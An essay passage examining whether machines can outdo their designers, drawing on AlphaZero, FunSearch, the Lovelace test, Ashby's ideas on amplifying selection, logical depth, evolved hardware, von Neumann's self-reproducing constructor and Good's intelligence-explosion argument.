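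Go was harder to explain in this way, because it has far more possible moves and nobody had written a good scoring formula for it. AlphaGo, a program by Google-owned DeepMind, instead used neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers set automatically from examples. It learned first from about 30 million positions in games between people and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times.

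AlphaZero, its successor, learned chess without human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, a learning method and a lot of computing power, and it played tens of millions of games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, which suggests that its advantage came mainly from better judgement.

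Samuel also had to write down 38 features for his program to consider, whereas nobody told AlphaZero to consider mobility or control of the centre. People still specified the game and what counted as winning, and they designed the network and the training.

If AlphaZero has knowledge of chess that people lack, people might be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that corresponded to ideas about chess. They kept only patterns that were both teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero played better on suitable positions after training on examples of it, and new if it appeared in AlphaZero's games in ways that human games did not account for.

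The researchers then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns. The grandmasters first solved some puzzles alone, then studied others alongside AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first.

This is weak evidence about how well people can learn from the program, because the study had only four players and some of their improvement may have come from practice with such puzzles. The puzzles also counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, so a player could improve his score by learning to imitate its style. The study is still useful for assessing Lovelace's objection, because if the patterns really were new to players of this strength, nobody had known them and passed them on to the program.

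### Originality in mathematics

Lovelace specifically denied that the engine could anticipate mathematical truths. Mathematics is a good place to test her claim because people can often check a result without trusting the machine that produced it.

In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Several mathematicians tried and failed to answer the question. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations are enough. The search took about eight days.

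People had done important work beforehand. Steve Winker had already shown that deriving any one of certain simpler equations would be enough, and EQP derived one of them. McCune also chose the program's rules of reasoning and the limits on its search. EQP did not learn from examples of human proofs. Its proof was short enough for people to check line by line, so they did not have to trust the program.

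FunSearch, a DeepMind system described in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), depended on human material in a different way. One problem it was given was to find the largest possible collection of eight-digit lists, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three lists form a line. Three lists form a line if, in every place, their digits are either all the same or all different. The largest collection mathematicians had found contained 496 lists, and FunSearch found one with 512.

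There are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible lists, and more than 10<sup>700</sup> ways to choose 512 of them, so the researchers could not try every collection. They wrote a program that built a collection by adding lists in order of priority, but left out the rule that set the priorities. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model proposed many versions of that rule, and a separate program scored the results. The model had learned from a large amount of code written by people.

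Checking the answer is much easier than finding it. For any two lists, only one other list completes a line, so a checker only has to confirm, for each pair, that this third list is not in the collection. A collection of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs (512 × 511 ÷ 2), which someone checking one pair a second could finish in about 36 hours.

Both results depended on people, who chose the problems, wrote the programs and, in FunSearch's case, supplied a vast store of earlier code. But each program produced something that mathematicians had looked for and not found. These results refute Lovelace's objection if she meant that a machine cannot arrive at a mathematical truth before any person does, but support it if she meant that a machine cannot do so until people tell it how to look. Human mathematicians, however, also learn how to look from other people.

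### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They thought that a machine could pass Turing's test by trickery, and wanted one that only a machine capable of originating something could pass. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
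2. The output is not the result of a hardware fault, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

The requirement about faults rules out the exception that Samuel allowed. Surprising the designer is not enough to meet the requirement about explanation, because the designer may be able to work out afterwards what happened.

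The difficulty is deciding what counts as an explanation. The designer of an ordinary program can record each step it takes. If that record is an explanation, no such program can pass the test, however inventive its output. But the clerk who works through a chess program by hand has a complete record of its steps and still doesn't know why the move is good. If an explanation must instead give reasons that a person can follow, the test becomes too easy, because a badly organised payroll program that its author no longer understands might pass by printing a wage slip.

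The test also depends on what the designer knows. If two engineers build identical machines that write the same story, but only one engineer understands how hers works, her machine fails while the other's could pass. The results could still differ if someone else with the designer's knowledge gave the explanation, because the two designers know different things. And if researchers eventually explain one of AlphaZero's moves, that move will no longer help AlphaZero pass, even though it will be just as good and just as new to chess as before.

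The test also does not require the output to be good. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed an alternative in which a human judge asks a machine for a story, poem or picture that meets conditions the judge chooses, then decides whether the result meets them. Riedl's test measures what the machine can make rather than what its designer fails to understand, but it no longer shows whether anything in the result was beyond the designer.

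Samuel's program could beat him at checkers even though he could explain how it chose its moves in terms of its search, its features and the adjustment of its weights. Because he could explain this, the program would probably fail the Lovelace test.

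## Whether selection can yield more design than the designer supplied

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what people put into a machine. Neither offered a way to measure it, but W. Ross Ashby did. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether a machine could show more design than its designer had given it, which the argument from design assumes is impossible. He developed his answer in his 1956 paper on intelligence amplifiers, where he treated solving a problem as selecting an answer from a set of possibilities.

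Producing possible answers is easy. Ashby imagined a child who doodles thirteen symbols from a set of 50 letters and signs. One possible result is cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, a true and useful equation. There are 50<sup>13</sup> possible doodles, or about 2<sup>73</sup>, so the equation can be coded as 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if we read each molecule's turns to the left or right as digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this code more than 100,000 times a second. Nobody learns trigonometry this way, because the air produces false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and so becomes "not more but less productive".

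Selection is measured in bits, one for each halving of the possibilities. Choosing one of four things takes 2 bits, and picking the true equation out of all the doodles takes about 73.

### The stoker, the sieve and the secretary

Ashby's imaginary critic argues that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. This is true of some machines. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out, a chess computer can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists every good move in advance. Ashby had to show that a designer can specify a selection without carrying it out himself.

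He compared the critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys. The engineer correctly says that no such machine can give out more work than a person puts in, and concludes that no machine can amplify a person's power. Yet a modern stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. His muscles lift the coal into the furnace, where it burns and makes the steam that turns the factory's wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the coal can hold far more energy than it takes to lift it.

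Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil, so he doesn't have to pick out any stones himself. Suppose he chooses one of four sieves, which is a 2-bit selection, and shovels in a thousand lumps, half of them stones. The sieve sorts each lump one way or the other, so it makes up to 1,000 bits of selection. The result depends on the mesh he chose and on the sizes of the lumps, which he never had to measure.

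Ashby's other example works less well. A man who knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to telephone Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection, so Ashby says that some amplification has occurred. But the man already knew which two of the 50,000 subscribers to consider. Narrowing 50,000 to two takes 14.6 bits, so if we count that knowledge along with his 1-bit choice, he selected as much as his secretary did.

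The example still shows that the amount of selection depends on the starting set, and that it is easy to leave out part of what someone brought to the task. An amplifier must get its extra output from somewhere. Ashby (1953) indexed one page of *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* under "Amplifier works by robbery". In this sense, the stoker takes energy from the coal and the gardener information from the stones.

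### The homeostat

Ashby's example of a machine making the second selection was the homeostat, which he had built. It had four connected boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. Every needle's movement affected the others, and the settings inside the boxes determined how strongly and in which direction. With unsuitable settings, a small push to one needle could send all four swinging away from the centre.

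Ashby wanted the needles to rest at the centre but had not worked out which settings would achieve this. If the needles did not settle there, the machine kept switching to other settings, which he had taken from a table of random numbers, until all four needles were stable. If a bystander then altered the settings or the connections, the machine would start searching again.

The boxes allowed about 300,000 combinations of settings, and the machine found one that passed a test Ashby had supplied. If only one combination could pass, finding it would have been an 18-bit selection. If one in a hundred could pass, it would have been a selection of between 6 and 7 bits.

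This is far less than the design that went into the homeostat itself. Ashby's journal gives a rule for how much selection it takes to specify a machine completely. If the machine has *n* possible states, the designer must choose which of the *n* states follows each one, which takes:

*n* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits

A machine with only eight states needs 8 × 3 = 24 bits, which is more than the homeostat could supply in a single search. Ashby seems to have been unsure what to conclude, since he wrote in 1953 that the homeostat did not amplify and in 1954 that it did.

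A good reason for the second answer is that the homeostat could be used again. If a thousand different disturbances each require a 6.6-bit selection, the machine makes 6,600 bits of selection in all without further work from its designer. Ashby's journal also connects amplification of control with repetition. By the same reasoning, a sieve that a gardener uses only once may take more effort to make than it saves.

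### Chance or experience

Ashby discussed the chess question in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings on feedback and control in machines, animals and societies. He said that a machine could make moves beyond its designer only if those moves came from a random source. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had led the building of von Neumann's computer at Princeton, replied that randomness adds no information. He thought the important question was whether the machine could gather statistics faster than its maker.

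Ashby's position followed from his view of machines. If every part of a machine behaves in a fixed way, and the designer chose the parts, then every trial the machine makes seems to come from the designer. In the 1956 paper he dealt with this by connecting the machine to a noisy vacuum tube, which would supply endless variations that the machine would block as soon as it had found what it needed.

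AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and its own games, gives each of them some support. It made some of its choices at random during training, because a program that always played the same game against itself would have little to learn from. Those choices contained no knowledge of chess, but AlphaZero improved by adjusting its play to the results of far more games than any person could play. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000, while AlphaZero played tens of millions.

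Bigelow therefore gave the better account of where AlphaZero's skill came from. A machine also doesn't need true randomness to try things its designer never thought of. The homeostat took its settings from a fixed table, so a second homeostat with the same table, in the same circumstances, could make the same trials in the same order. The table was enough because nobody had chosen its numbers for the job. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) presents the novelty of the homeostat's behaviour as purely a result of randomisation. This overstates the role of randomisation, because if the needles had been disconnected from the switches, the same random numbers would have produced settings no better than chance.

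Bigelow's account also leaves unclear what a machine can learn by playing against itself, and how that learning could exceed what its designer put in. People usually gather statistics about something outside themselves, such as the weather, but AlphaZero's games involved only the rules, the program and some random choices. The rules had settled which moves were good before the program ran.

### How long a search takes

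Even a machine that can recognise an answer may never find it. Ashby's thousand components would need 100<sup>1000</sup> trials if tested together, but only 100,000 if each could be set separately.

A combination lock shows the same difference on a smaller scale. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a burglar needs at most 40 trials. The burglar does not have to be any cleverer, because the clicks let him find each digit separately. *Chess*, ashby.info's index to Ashby's journal entries on the game, records his similar remark in 1961 that knowing intermediate goals can cut the time of a search "fabulously".

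Many problems lie between these extremes. The right wage for miners depends partly on the price of coal, so a planner cannot settle either one separately. Ashby argued that parts of an economy often stay constant for a while, which temporarily breaks a large problem into smaller ones. He admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

He also described several ways to narrow a search before it begins:

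- **Models.** Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams looked for an unknown planet by calculating on paper. They found Neptune in a few months, when searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.
- **Connections between parts.** Four separate sticks can move in 24 independent ways, but once they are the legs of a chair, they can move in only six.
- **Continuity.** If a slightly longer wing makes an aircraft slightly better, a designer can keep going in that direction. This stops working where a small change has an abrupt effect, as it can near the speed of sound.
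- **Past experience.** In one of Ashby's examples, a searcher who knows nothing about where the solutions lie needs about 3.6 trials on average. One who has learned their pattern needs about 2.4.

Chess has little continuity, since moving a rook by one square can change a winning position into a losing one. But Ashby exaggerated the difficulty of looking ahead. He assumed that each side had ten men and that each man could move to six squares. He calculated that a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to examine two moves by each player. That is right only if all ten men move in every turn. In ordinary chess a player moves one man, so Ashby's assumptions give about 60 choices a turn and 60<sup>4</sup>, or 13 million, possibilities, which the machine would examine in 13 seconds.

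The fastest search halves the possibilities with each yes-or-no question. It can identify one of 50,000 telephone numbers with 16 answers, and one of Ashby's 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations with 6,644. Ashby took this as a lower limit on search time, equal to the time needed to write the answer in binary. The search still needs a source for the answers to its questions, which for the lock is the clicks.

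Some problems divide into separate parts, and a search can exploit this. The division is a property of the problem, so the designer does not supply it and may not even know about it. Ashby hoped his method could find a way to organise society that would keep unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year. These conditions take a minute to write down. But if the machine tried its proposals on a real economy, people would have to live through every failure, so the method would depend on a good enough model of the economy.

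### The information limit

One version of "nothing comes out that was not put in" is a theorem about algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros contain very little of it, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly contain about a million bits, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

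Write *K* for algorithmic information. When a program runs without any random choices:

*K*(output) ≤ *K*(program) + *K*(input) + *c*

The proof is that a program and its input together give a recipe for the output, which is to run the program on the input. The shortest recipe cannot be longer than this one. The constant *c* covers the few instructions needed to join the program and the input, and does not grow with the output.

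Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* uses this limit to argue that machines cannot keep inventing. Its author, the computer engineer Eric Holloway, tells the story of a king who is about to buy a machine that will produce new inventions for ever. The king's adviser reasons as follows:

1. The machine has a shortest possible recipe, which is 100 lines long.
2. Each of its inventions is new, so each must contain at least one line that cannot be derived from the others.
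3. After 1,000 inventions, the shortest recipe for all of them together must have at least 1,000 lines.
4. But the machine's own recipe produces all of them and has only 100 lines, which is a contradiction.

Holloway concludes that computers can never originate anything. The adviser also tells the king that human inventiveness need not have this limit, because people may not be machines.

The argument depends on the claim that every new invention contains something that cannot be derived. A short program cannot keep inventing in that sense, but few real inventions would meet that definition. The adders that NVIDIA's program found all follow from the rules for combining columns. A short program could list every possible grouping, including the best ones, so these designs add almost no algorithmic information to the rules, even though the engineers had not known them.

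Holloway's machine also uses randomness, and random digits count as input under the limit. A 100-line program that tosses a coin a million times can produce a million bits of algorithmic information. A list of coin tosses is not an invention, so high algorithmic information is not a good sign of inventiveness either. People take in a great deal of information through their eyes and ears, but a machine with a camera and a microphone can too, so the limit gives no reason to treat people and machines differently.

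The limit applies to a program's whole output, not to each item in it. A tiny program that counts upwards forever will eventually print every number, including numbers whose digits encode the plans of a jet engine. Any one of these numbers can contain far more algorithmic information than the program. But a person who wants the jet engine must also specify where in the list to look, and that instruction would be about as long as the plans. Similarly, a right answer among the doodles of Ashby's child is worth little until somebody selects it.

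Chess gives a clearer test of whether the limit restricts what machines can do. A competent programmer who plays chess badly could write a program for perfect chess in an afternoon. It would take only a few pages, containing the rules and an instruction to work backwards from every finished game, marking each position as won, lost or drawn for the player whose turn it is. The program could then play without ever giving away a win or a draw. Its complete table of best moves would contain hardly more algorithmic information than those few pages.

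Nobody can run this program to the end. Chess has about 10<sup>44</sup> possible positions. If NVIDIA's Rubin processor handled one position per operation at its peak rate, it would need about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> years, more than four billion times the age of the universe. The obstacle is time and memory, not missing information. The example also counts against Ashby's remark at the Macy conference, because the program could make far better moves than its designer without a random source.

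The limit is therefore true, but it does not show that a machine can do no more than its author. By this measure, a beginner who knows the rules of chess already has nearly all the information in perfect play, yet cannot play well.

### Logical depth

The beginner lacks the results of an enormous calculation. In the 1980s, the American physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of such calculation called logical depth. An object's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it.

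A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them almost at once. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program, though long, only has to contain the tosses and print them. The table of perfect chess is probably very deep, since its program is short and nobody knows a quick way to run it. Another program could contain the whole table and print it directly, but Bennett's measure excludes that program because it is far longer than necessary, and because somebody would have to calculate the table before writing the program.

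| Object | Algorithmic information | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Low | Low |
| A million coin tosses | High | Low |
| A table of perfect chess moves | Low | Probably very high |

Bennett proved that no fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by a very unlikely accident. A deep object therefore takes time to produce, whatever the source of its algorithmic information. This explains how AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself. The rules of chess already determined which moves were good, but finding those moves took computation, and AlphaZero did more of it than its designers could have done in their lifetimes.

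Logical depth is an imperfect measure of design, because a long calculation can produce a deep but useless result. It is also usually impossible to calculate an object's depth or its algorithmic information, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces the object. Nobody can, for example, calculate the depth of AlphaZero's chess and subtract what its programmers supplied. Bennett's idea does account for the work needed to produce an object, which the information limit leaves out. Two objects can contain the same amount of information even though one took vastly more work to produce.

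### Thompson's evolved circuit

In self-play, a program works out the consequences of rules that people wrote. A search that tests physical objects can also use facts that nobody has written down. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported using a computer to evolve a circuit on a real chip.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small circuits, or cells, whose functions and connections a user can change by loading a string of binary digits. Thompson used a corner of ten cells by ten, which took 1,800 digits to specify. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Its output was to stay at five volts for one tone and at zero for the other.

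Telling the tones apart is hard because the circuit's cells react within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle. An engineer would normally give the circuit a clock to measure the tones against, or add components that respond slowly, but Thompson provided neither.

The computer started with 50 random strings of digits. It loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It then made a new set of 50, mostly by combining parts of the better strings and changing a few digits at random, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations. At five seconds each, 250,000 tests take about two weeks. There are 2<sup>1800</sup> possible strings, a number with 542 digits, so testing strings at random for two weeks would have been almost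 hopeless. The search worked because many small changes to a circuit produced small changes in its score, the kind of continuity Ashby had relied on.

The early circuits were useless. By about generation 220, the best one mostly copied the tone from its input to its output. Around generation 3,500, the circuit was separating the two tones reliably, using fewer than 40 of the 100 cells. A few of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electrical effects between nearby parts, which engineers normally try to prevent.

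Thompson had specified the task, the scoring method, the chip and the breeding procedure, but not the circuit, which he could not at first explain. He and a colleague later worked out much of how it functioned. It depended on physical properties of that piece of silicon that Thompson had not measured and the software did not contain. The tests selected circuits that used these properties.

The same dependence made the circuit unreliable. It worked less well when Thompson loaded the digits into another part of the same chip, although about a hundred more generations restored its performance. It also worked properly only over a range of about 10°C, similar to the temperature range during the experiment. Intel's engineers copied floor tiles and hose lengths because details they had never chosen might affect their chips. Thompson's circuit relied on such details, but his search left no record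 of which ones. In later experiments he tested circuits on several chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly.

The circuit shows that a search can find and use a physical effect that the person who set up the search did not know was there. It is not an example of a machine beating expert engineers at a useful job, since telling two tones apart is easy with ordinary components and a design that works on only one chip is no use to a manufacturer.

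### NASA's evolved antenna

An antenna from NASA's Ames Research Center did reach practical use. The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, carried antennas that a team including Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden had evolved by computer.

The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres across, send at one frequency and receive at another, and give a strong enough signal over a wide range of directions. The team's program described each antenna as a list of building instructions, such as extending the wire, turning it or starting a branch. Other software simulated each antenna's signal and scored it against the requirements. The program kept and altered the better lists, and the antennas it produced looked like bent paper clips.

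The team first built a design that met NASA's requirements. Then the mission's planned orbit changed, and the antennas also had to send a signal straight up. The first design could not do this. To simplify the search, the team had made the program evolve one arm and copy it to make four, and this symmetry cancelled the signal directly overhead. Further selection among these four-armed antennas could not have fixed the problem. People had to notice the cause and let the program evolve a single-armed antenna instead. The program then produced a suitable replacement in about a month.

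A contractor had also designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. According to the team, the evolved antenna took about three months of one person's work and the conventional one about five. In the team's tests, two evolved antennas worked at 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two of the contractor's. The team compared its antenna with only one rival design, not with the best that any engineer could have produced, but the contractor's engineers had tools, training and a real order to fill.

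Unlike Thompson's chip, the simulated antennas had no contact with the physical world until the team built them. Physicists had known the equations behind the simulation since the nineteenth century, so the antenna's shape followed from known laws and NASA's requirements, much as good chess moves follow from the rules. The program's contribution was to try thousands of shapes and calculate how each would behave. Thompson's search also gathered facts about a piece of silicon. Each search produced a design that the people involved had not thought of, and each could go wrong because of something they had overlooked.

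### The person and the environment

The systems scientist Roger Conant reprinted Ashby's chess paper in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981), a collection of Ashby's work. His introduction to the chapter, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, gives Ashby's conclusion that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer put in, if it can use information from its own experience. In Ashby's view, the machine's true designer is both the person who specified it and the environment that sends it this information.

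In his journal for 1953, Ashby concluded that a designer's share of a machine is a meaningful fraction only if different specifications always lead to different machines. Evolved hardware does not meet this condition. Thompson might have ended with a circuit that behaved the same way if he had started with different random strings, so part of what he supplied made no difference to the result. He and the silicon both contributed to the circuit, but we cannot give his share as a percentage.

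A supporter of the original objection, that a machine cannot contain more than its designer put there, could say that Ashby has conceded the point. He broadens what counts as the designer until it includes the source of everything the machine contains. Descartes similarly argued that an effect with some extra perfection must have had a further cause.

Ashby noticed this kind of problem in his own later work. In a 1962 paper, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby denied that any system can really organise itself. If something outside a system changes its organisation, the system has not organised itself. If we count the outside influence as part of the system, we have a larger system whose rules never changed. We face the same choice in deciding what to count as the designer. Thompson's circuit has more design than Thompson gave it,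 but it cannot have more than Thompson and everything else that shaped it supplied together.

Ashby concedes that design has to come from somewhere, but he does not concede his critic's objection that the device "can do no more than he can". That objection is about a person, the designer, and it is false if the environment can supply what the designer lacks. Calling the environment a designer is somewhat misleading, because the silicon in Thompson's chip specified nothing, and its properties influenced the design through the tests.

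More seriously, Ashby's formula includes what the person and the environment supply but omits what calculation adds. The perfect chess program would need no information from any environment, yet it would still outplay the person who wrote it. Much of what AlphaZero and the antenna program achieved also came from calculation. A supporter of the objection can reply that the person supplied the rules from which all of this follows. That is true, but supplying the rules does not make the person any better at chess. Likewise, the stoker could not have turned the factory's wheels with his arms, even though the conservation of energy accounts for all their motion.

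## Whether machines can make machines more capable than themselves

A person can write a program that plays chess better than they do. If a machine could also make a machine more capable than itself, and that machine could do the same, machines might keep improving long after their first designers had stopped work. In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann discussed a simpler form of this question, about building rather than thinking. He asked whether a machine can put together another machine that does more than the first one can.

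### Two obvious answers that contradict each other

Most machines produce things unlike themselves. The computers of 1949, for example, read and produced punched tape, which could not compute anything. Von Neumann considered machines that produce other machines, and compared them by what he called complication, meaning the complexity of what a machine can do rather than of its structure. A million gears welded into a lump have a complex structure but almost no complication.

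John von Neumann noticed that people can easily persuade themselves of either of two opposite beliefs. One, drawn from factories, is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it, and if machine A builds machine B, A apparently needs a complete description of B as well as rules for building it. Each generation would then be simpler than the last.

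The other belief comes from observing living things. Organisms produce others as complicated as themselves, and over time simple organisms have given rise to much more complicated ones. Von Neumann accepted that genes need to supply only a few cues to produce a baby, because they act only inside another human being. But he saw that this does not explain evolution, which began with simple organisms in lifeless surroundings. He found it inconceivable that the first organisms contained any description of the later ones.

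He suggested each belief is true of machines of a certain size. Below a critical size, a machine can make only simpler machines. Above it, a machine can make others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process could become "explosive". For machines made of one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he thought the critical number of parts would be in the millions, though he admitted he had no good estimate. He also said the idea would remain vague until somebody defined complication properly.

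Von Neumann required that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on changes to its descendants. This requirement excludes growing crystals, which would otherwise seem to be a counterexample because they make more of themselves from very simple parts.

### A machine that builds from descriptions

Von Neumann designed a machine on paper to show that the belief from factories is not a general law. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In lectures to friends in 1948, he had listed eight kinds of parts. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine catches parts that bump into it and tests them to identify them. For example, a part that shrinks when stimulated is a muscle.

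The choice of parts matters because if a whole organism counted as one part, there would be nothing left to explain, but if only atoms counted, questions of physics and chemistry would obscure the problem. Von Neumann acknowledged that taking his parts for granted left out half the problem, possibly the more important half.

The machine works from a description rather than copying an example. A machine's parts join in all directions, so anything copying it directly would have trouble keeping track of which parts it had already examined. A description can be a single row of symbols. Von Neumann made the row out of girders, with a side piece attached for a 1 and none for a 0.

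Let *d*(X) be the row that describes a machine X. The constructor, U, has three units:

1. The copier takes *d*(X) and makes two copies of it.
2. The builder reads one copy, uses it up and assembles X.
3. The controller runs the copier and then the builder, ties X to the remaining copy and cuts them both loose.

The result is:

U + *d*(X) → U, and X + *d*(X)

Nothing prevents X from being U itself:

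U + *d*(U) → U, and U + *d*(U)

The constructor has now made another constructor and supplied it with a description. This leaves the original without its own description, unless the copier makes three copies instead of two.

Von Neumann could design U to read a description of itself without circularity, because each unit's design specifies what it does with any description. He could therefore finish designing U before choosing what to feed it. The description *d*(U) also doesn't have to contain an endless series of descriptions of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, treats this double use of the description, which is both interpreted and copied, as the fundamental feature of the design.

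None of the three units can reproduce by itself. The controller only switches the other two on, joins things together and separates them. A defender of the causal principle would therefore have trouble finding a part that already had the ability, since it depends on how the units work together.

### How offspring can do more than their parents

So far the offspring only equals its parent. Now let D be some other machine, such as a calculator, and give the constructor a description of itself with D attached:

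U + *d*(U + D) → U, and U + D + *d*(U + D)

The parent could build but not calculate, and the offspring can do both. By von Neumann's measure, it is more complicated than its parent.

The result is limited because the parent carried the plans for the calculator all along. The step from plans to a working calculator happens once, and the next generation is U + D again, so further growth needs a new description.

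Von Neumann considered what happens if one element changes at random. A change in U itself usually stops the parent from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that specifies U usually makes the offspring sterile. But if the change is in the part that specifies D, the offspring can still reproduce, and its descendants will inherit its slightly different attachment.

Suppose the description has 1,000 lines, 900 for U and 100 for D, and one random line changes in each offspring. About nine in ten changes then fall in U and probably leave the offspring sterile. If one in a hundred changes to D is an improvement, then one offspring in a thousand is both fertile and better than its parent, or about a thousand in a million.

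A line of descendants could therefore acquire more and more abilities while U stayed the same. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought this was the main lesson for biology. *From Idea to Reality* quotes his remark that evolution can produce more complex organisms by extending the genetic instructions, without redesigning the basic biochemical machinery each time.

The design shows that construction itself does not limit how capable the new machine can be, but it does not explain where useful descriptions come from. U would build a jet engine if given the right description, but it would also build a useless tangle of girders if given a description of one. Ashby's doodling child had the same difficulty, since selecting good strings of symbols is harder than producing strings.

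In an unfinished manuscript begun in 1952, von Neumann listed five questions about machines that build machines. The last, on evolution, was whether such machines could progress from simple types to more complicated and efficient ones. He expected to answer yes to the questions about construction and reproduction, but he did not claim to have solved the last, which he thought first needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

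The manuscript replaced the floating parts with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. The design had no source of energy and no way to repair itself. One machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares, far more than the computers of the time could handle. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995.

### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, who had taught physics in Oslo, ran experiments to test whether complexity grows. Unlike von Neumann, he started with things that could already reproduce. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he did his first trials by hand on graph paper. In 1953 he began using von Neumann's computer at Princeton, working night shifts when it was free from defence work.

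His world was a row of squares, each either empty or containing a whole number. At every step, a number *n* produced a copy of itself *n* squares away, in one direction if it was positive and in the other if it was negative. A 3 in the tenth square might produce another 3 in the thirteenth. If two numbers would have landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation.

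These numbers reproduced and passed changes on to their descendants. Many people would consider that enough for evolution, but Barricelli was disappointed. He wrote that however long the process ran, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. Numbers formed groups whose members helped one another reproduce. Over thousands of generations at Princeton, he saw groups that repaired damage and others that lived as parasites. In 1959 and 1960 he made groups play a simple game whenever they competed for a square. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill increased. The results varied from run to run, and in at least one case a parasite stopped its host from improving further.

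Reproduction with inherited changes is therefore not enough to make complexity grow. The rules of the world must also favor greater complexity. The decisive improvement, from plain numbers to groups of numbers, came when Barricelli himself rewrote the rules.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Random changes are a slow way to improve a design. A machine that understood its own design might choose better changes, and the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected this to have dramatic results. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted that machines would eventually take over the design of their successors. His argument, with the unstated comparison filled in, goes like this:

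1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

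Good (1962) had earlier described how this might begin. If people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a baby for many times the cost, and one equal to the baby Newton for only slightly more than that. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

Like von Neumann's constructor, Good's baby Newton receives a description of itself. The constructor only follows and copies its description, but the baby Newton has to improve on it. The constructor's descendants can acquire calculators and other attachments without getting better at construction, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the machines to get better at design.

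The first premise is a definition, so it cannot show that an ultraintelligent machine is possible. The second is hard to dispute. The main difficulty is the step from the third statement to the fourth, because a machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Since it can improve on any machine people can design, it can improve on itself.

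Chalmers's repair works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. Good compared his machine with any one person, but nobody is likely to design such a machine alone, since even the Intel 4004 was the work of several people. Suppose a thousand engineers design a machine that is a better designer than each of them. Together, they might still be better designers than the machine. In that case they have made something the machine could not have designed, and the argument does not show that the machine can design its own successor.

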